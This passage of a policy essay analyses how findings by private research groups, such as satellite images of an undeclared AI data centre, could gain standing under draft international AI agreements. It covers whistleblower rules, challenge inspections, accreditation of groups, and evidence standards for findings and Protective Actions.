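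The drafters do not seem to have worked this route out fully. The inspected state and "the Party that called for the inspection" must both approve the inspectors, but when an inspection begins with the division, no party has called for it. The council may also seek more information from "Parties or non-Parties". That could include a satellite company or a research group, although elsewhere the draft mostly uses "non-Party" for states that have not joined.

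Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless its council blocks it, whereas both MIRI drafts require council approval first. In the book version, eight of the 15 council members can approve an inspection, and no state has a veto. In the paper, the United States and China can each block inspections on their own territory. An outside finding about either of the two countries most likely to build dangerous AI might therefore not lead to an inspection, however good the finding was. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they doubt either country would join an agreement it could not control. They expect each to rely heavily on its own intelligence services.

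The plan also lists open-source intelligence among the ways to locate existing chips, alongside supply-chain records, monitoring of electricity use and whistleblowers. But it gives the job to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and Article X does not mention published research by private groups.

The paper's Article IV could give outside findings an indirect effect. It obliges a state that discovers a prohibited training run on its territory, "whether through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", to report the run and halt it. "Otherwise" is broad enough to include a newspaper story. But a government could argue that reading an allegation is not the same as discovering a run, so the duty would probably begin only after its own officials had confirmed the story.

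Research on verification technology tends to concentrate on declared sites and insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, ranging from security features built into chips to measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Devices attached to chips cannot reveal a building that nobody has declared. A private group with satellite images is most likely to be useful before inspectors know where to install such devices.

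### Whether a private group could count as a whistleblower

Both MIRI drafts protect "Covered Whistleblowers", individuals who in good faith give the agency or a state credible information about a breach, including undeclared data centres and concealed chips. Examples include employees, contractors, "researchers, and other persons with material information".

"Researchers" may mean people who work on AI, since the drafts generally use the word that way. But the phrase that follows it is very broad, and the definition does not require a person to have worked inside the project or learned a secret. An analyst who studies commercial satellite images of a foreign site and sends the results to the agency could therefore qualify.

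The analyst's organisation probably could not qualify, because the definition refers to individuals and several of the benefits, such as asylum and protection for family members, make sense only for people. A group could get around this limit by having each of its analysts sign the submission.

If the analysts qualified as whistleblowers, states would have to prevent retaliation against them through dismissal, threats, lawsuits or imprisonment, and ill-treating them would itself breach the treaty. This protection could matter a good deal to a researcher with family in the accused country. But the analysts would have no say in the case and, unlike a complainant under the Aarhus Convention, could not require anyone to consider their evidence.

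The protection is also limited to people who inform the agency or a state, so an analyst who only publishes a report might not qualify. Publishing is also risky because both drafts restrict research that would undermine verification. A government that disliked a detailed account of how a state had hidden its chips might call it a manual for evasion. That argument would be weak, since the listed examples of restricted research concern training methods and chips, but a clause protecting published reports on compliance would remove the doubt.

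The paper creates a more serious problem for sources inside the United States or China. Under Article X, paragraph 2, the technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary. Paragraph 4 requires the body to give both governments all the information it receives and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre in China, the body would appear to have to give Beijing the report. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general one on sharing. Even with the name removed, however, details in the report could identify the engineer, for example if it described a room that only six people had entered. The book version avoids most of this problem because its agency has no duty to pass everything to two governments.

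### The hidden data centre

The example of the building beside the fertiliser works can be adapted to AI with few changes. The satellite images stay the same, but the shipping records now show imports of transformers, industrial chillers and fibre-optic cable. The research group estimates from the cooling equipment that the building could hold 10,000 advanced AI chips. The state belongs to an agreement like the book version, but it has not declared the site and says the building is a warehouse.

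Under both drafts, a state must declare any cluster of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips would be a breach even if it were switched off, so the group does not have to prove what the chips are doing. The images do not show any chips, however, and this is the weakness in the evidence. Ordinary servers and cryptocurrency-mining machines also need power and cooling, and the state would not necessarily have to declare them.

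Time matters more here than in the nuclear or chemical case. The drafts rate one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the drafts' limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about 56 hours. The state could complete a prohibited run and copy the model to another country before replying to a question about the building.

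An agreement could give the group's report one or more of five kinds of standing, ordered from weakest to strongest.

### The agency may assess findings

The least demanding rule would confirm that staff may read and test what outsiders send them:

> The Agency may receive and assess relevant information from any source, including private persons and organisations. It shall use the same methods to search for such information about every Party. The Agency's receipt of information places no duty on any Party.

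The IAEA already works in roughly this way without an express rule, and has defended the practice for years. The MIRI drafts prepare the information division for evidence from states and individuals but do not mention organisations or published work, which risks the same dispute.

Accused governments would object that outside scrutiny falls mainly on open societies, as it seems to under the Aarhus Convention. An American data centre appears in planning applications, electricity filings and the local press, while someone who photographed a substation in a closed country might be arrested.

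The second sentence of the clause is meant to reduce this problem, for example by having the agency buy satellite images of every member on the same schedule. The chip supply chain would also help. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. There may therefore be records in an open country of chips in a closed one. This works less well for China, which has its own growing chip industry.

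In the example, staff would first check the address against the state's register of chips, which the state must update every 90 days. They could then buy thermal images to see whether the building gives off as much heat as the group's estimate implies. If the roof is cold, the case is probably over. If it is hot, the agency has a reason to look further, but the state is still not obliged to explain the heat.

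### States may cite findings in questions

A second rule would let any government turn the finding into a formal question:

> A Party may ask another Party to clarify any matter that causes it concern, and may rely on information from any source in doing so. The requesting Party shall identify the place and the provision concerned and attach the information on which it relies. The other Party shall answer within five days and explain how its answer resolves the concern.

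Article XI in both MIRI drafts already provides most of this. Any party may raise a concern, and the party questioned must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Scher and colleagues started from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit and halved it because digital developments spread so quickly. They think even five days may be too long. Their text does not specify what counts as clarification, so the last sentence above uses the convention's requirement that the answer resolve the doubt.

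Outside reports could overwhelm officials. AI can write a plausible study of a suspicious building in minutes, so a hostile government could submit a hundred questions, each with its own study and five-day deadline. Officials might then miss the study that mattered. Russia's long reply in the Navalny case shows that governments will use volume as a tactic even without AI.

Limiting how many questions one state may have open against another would do more good than testing the quality of reports, because low-quality reports can now look very professional. The agency could also merge questions about the same site. A limit would do harm if a state really is hiding many sites, so the council should be able to lift it. Honest governments would have to choose their best cases, but this would be a small burden.

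A government that took up the report on the data centre could ask what the building stores and why a warehouse needs industrial chillers. It would not have to name the group or endorse its estimate. If the state being questioned merely repeated that the building was a warehouse, it would breach its duty to explain. Because a training run could finish before the answer was due, asking would be more useful for exposing an undeclared site than for stopping what happens there. Satellite images taken during the five days allowed for an answer could still be valuable, since moving 10,000 chips and their equipment would take many lorries.

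### Findings may support an inspection request

The third rule concerns access to the building:

> A request for a challenge inspection may rest on information from any source. The requesting Party shall submit all the information it relies on and state how it checked anything it did not collect itself. The Agency shall try to confirm private information with its original source before the Council votes. Knowingly relying on false information is an abuse of the right to request an inspection.

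This follows the open approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention and is compatible with the term "credible information" in the MIRI drafts. It also partly defines "credible", which the drafts leave undefined.

Forged evidence becomes a serious worry here. Image generators can produce a convincing picture of a data centre that does not exist. A forger might want to get foreign inspectors into a military computing site. This would cause trouble even if the inspectors saw nothing secret, because the MIRI drafts let officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before the state must give access. The drafts also allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a few good forgeries could use up inspections that the agency needed elsewhere.

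Satellite images are relatively easy to authenticate. The agency could compare an image with the original kept by the company that took it, and with any image a competitor's satellite may have taken of the same place that week. It could make both checks in hours. Shipping records are harder to authenticate, although the exporting country's customs office can often confirm a large sale. Leaked documents and anonymous messages are harder still. The MIRI drafts allow anonymous reports. It would be sensible to let anonymous material guide where the agency looks, but not to let it serve as the only basis for a request.

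If the requesting state has confirmed the images and at least some of the shipments, the group's report should be enough to justify an inspection. In the book version, the inspection would need eight votes. Inspectors would then have access within a day, and they could easily tell 10,000 AI chips from stored fertiliser. A delay would be more damaging than in a nuclear case because chips leave no residue comparable to the uranium particles at Turquzabad. If the state emptied the building before inspectors arrived, they might find only cables, cooling pipes and an unusually large electricity supply.

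### Accredited groups may file alerts that need an answer

All the rules so far depend on the agency's curiosity or a government's willingness to act. A fourth would give selected private groups a right of their own:

> An accredited organisation may submit a reasoned alert about a suspected breach, with its evidence and methods. Within seven days the Agency shall either ask the Party concerned for clarification or tell the organisation why it will not. The Party shall answer the Agency within five days. The Agency shall tell the organisation whether it considers the matter resolved.

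The reasoned alert comes from Article 90 of the EU's AI Act. The duty to respond is closer to the procedure for private complaints under the Aarhus Convention, except that the accused state's reply would stay confidential to protect sensitive details of the site.

Which groups gained standing would depend largely on who granted accreditation. If governments did, they would keep out their critics and let in organisations they controlled. If a neutral committee did, most qualified groups would probably still come from countries with a free press and rich donors. China could reasonably ask why a handful of American institutes should have a right to question it when independent Chinese groups could not safely question anyone.

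An independent panel could accredit groups based on their methods, their record of correcting mistakes and their openness about funding. States could comment on an application but not veto it. Each group might be allowed a few alerts a year and lose its accreditation for knowingly submitting a false one. These rules would not create independent groups in countries that outlaw them. Letting exiles and foreign universities submit work on those countries might help, but they would have fewer local sources. The complaint that countries allowing independent groups would face more scrutiny is therefore partly right, and China might refuse to join an agreement that gave outside groups this role.

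The argument for the rule is again that governments are reluctant to accuse one another. In a system led by two powers, smaller states may be especially unwilling to offend either. The agency would need enough staff to meet the seven-day deadline, which the Aarhus committee could not meet with its present backlog.

With accreditation, the group could file its report on the data centre directly with the agency. The agency would then have to ask the state about the building or explain why the evidence was too weak to justify asking. If the state said the building was a warehouse, the information division could add its own thermal images and take the case to the council. Without accreditation, the group could still write to the agency under the first rule, but the agency would not have to respond.

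### Corroborated findings may count in a ruling

The strongest rule would let the council use private information when it decides whether a state has broken the agreement:

> In deciding whether a Party has breached this Agreement, the Council may consider information from any source, provided the Party has had a fair opportunity to examine and answer it. Private information may support a finding only if the Agency has obtained or checked independent evidence that corroborates it. Reports that derive from the same source count as one. No Party may rely on uncorroborated private information to justify the use of force.

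Neither MIRI draft sets a standard of proof for finding a violation. Once the council determines that a state has committed one, it may under Article XI order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. A majority decides in the book version, while the paper requires the United States and China to agree, so that neither country could be found in breach against its will.

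Requiring corroboration might reward obstruction, since the accused state controls the building and can keep out anyone who might confirm the report. But under the drafts, refusing to admit inspectors within 24 hours is itself a breach if the council has properly called for the inspection. The council could rule on that refusal without deciding whether the group was right about the chips, much as the IAEA's Board based its 2025 finding on Iran's failure to cooperate. The paper's veto would let the two most powerful members block such a ruling against themselves, whatever the rules of evidence.

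The last sentence of the clause addresses a danger specific to these drafts. Article XII lets a state take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty or imminently intends to. These can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. They should normally be a last resort, but in an emergency a state need not try sanctions first. The state must publish its purpose and targets but not its evidence, and the council reviews the action only after it has begun. The text does not exclude private information, so a forged report could help justify bombing a building that no inspector had entered.

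Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its security, and that an explicit threat of force will deter cheating. Both points have some merit. But under Article XII, the other members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. They could withhold that promise from a state that acted on an unconfirmed private report. A government that believed superintelligence was days away might attack anyway, but it would have to defend the decision without the treaty's protection.

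In the example, if inspectors found the chips, the council could easily rule on what they saw and barely mention the research group. The group's report would matter more if inspectors found a powerful electricity supply and rows of empty racks. The council could then support a finding with a chip manufacturer's sales records and private images of lorries leaving the site that week, which the agency had confirmed with the satellite company. If the council had only the original report and the state's denial, it could ask for an inspection but should not find a breach.
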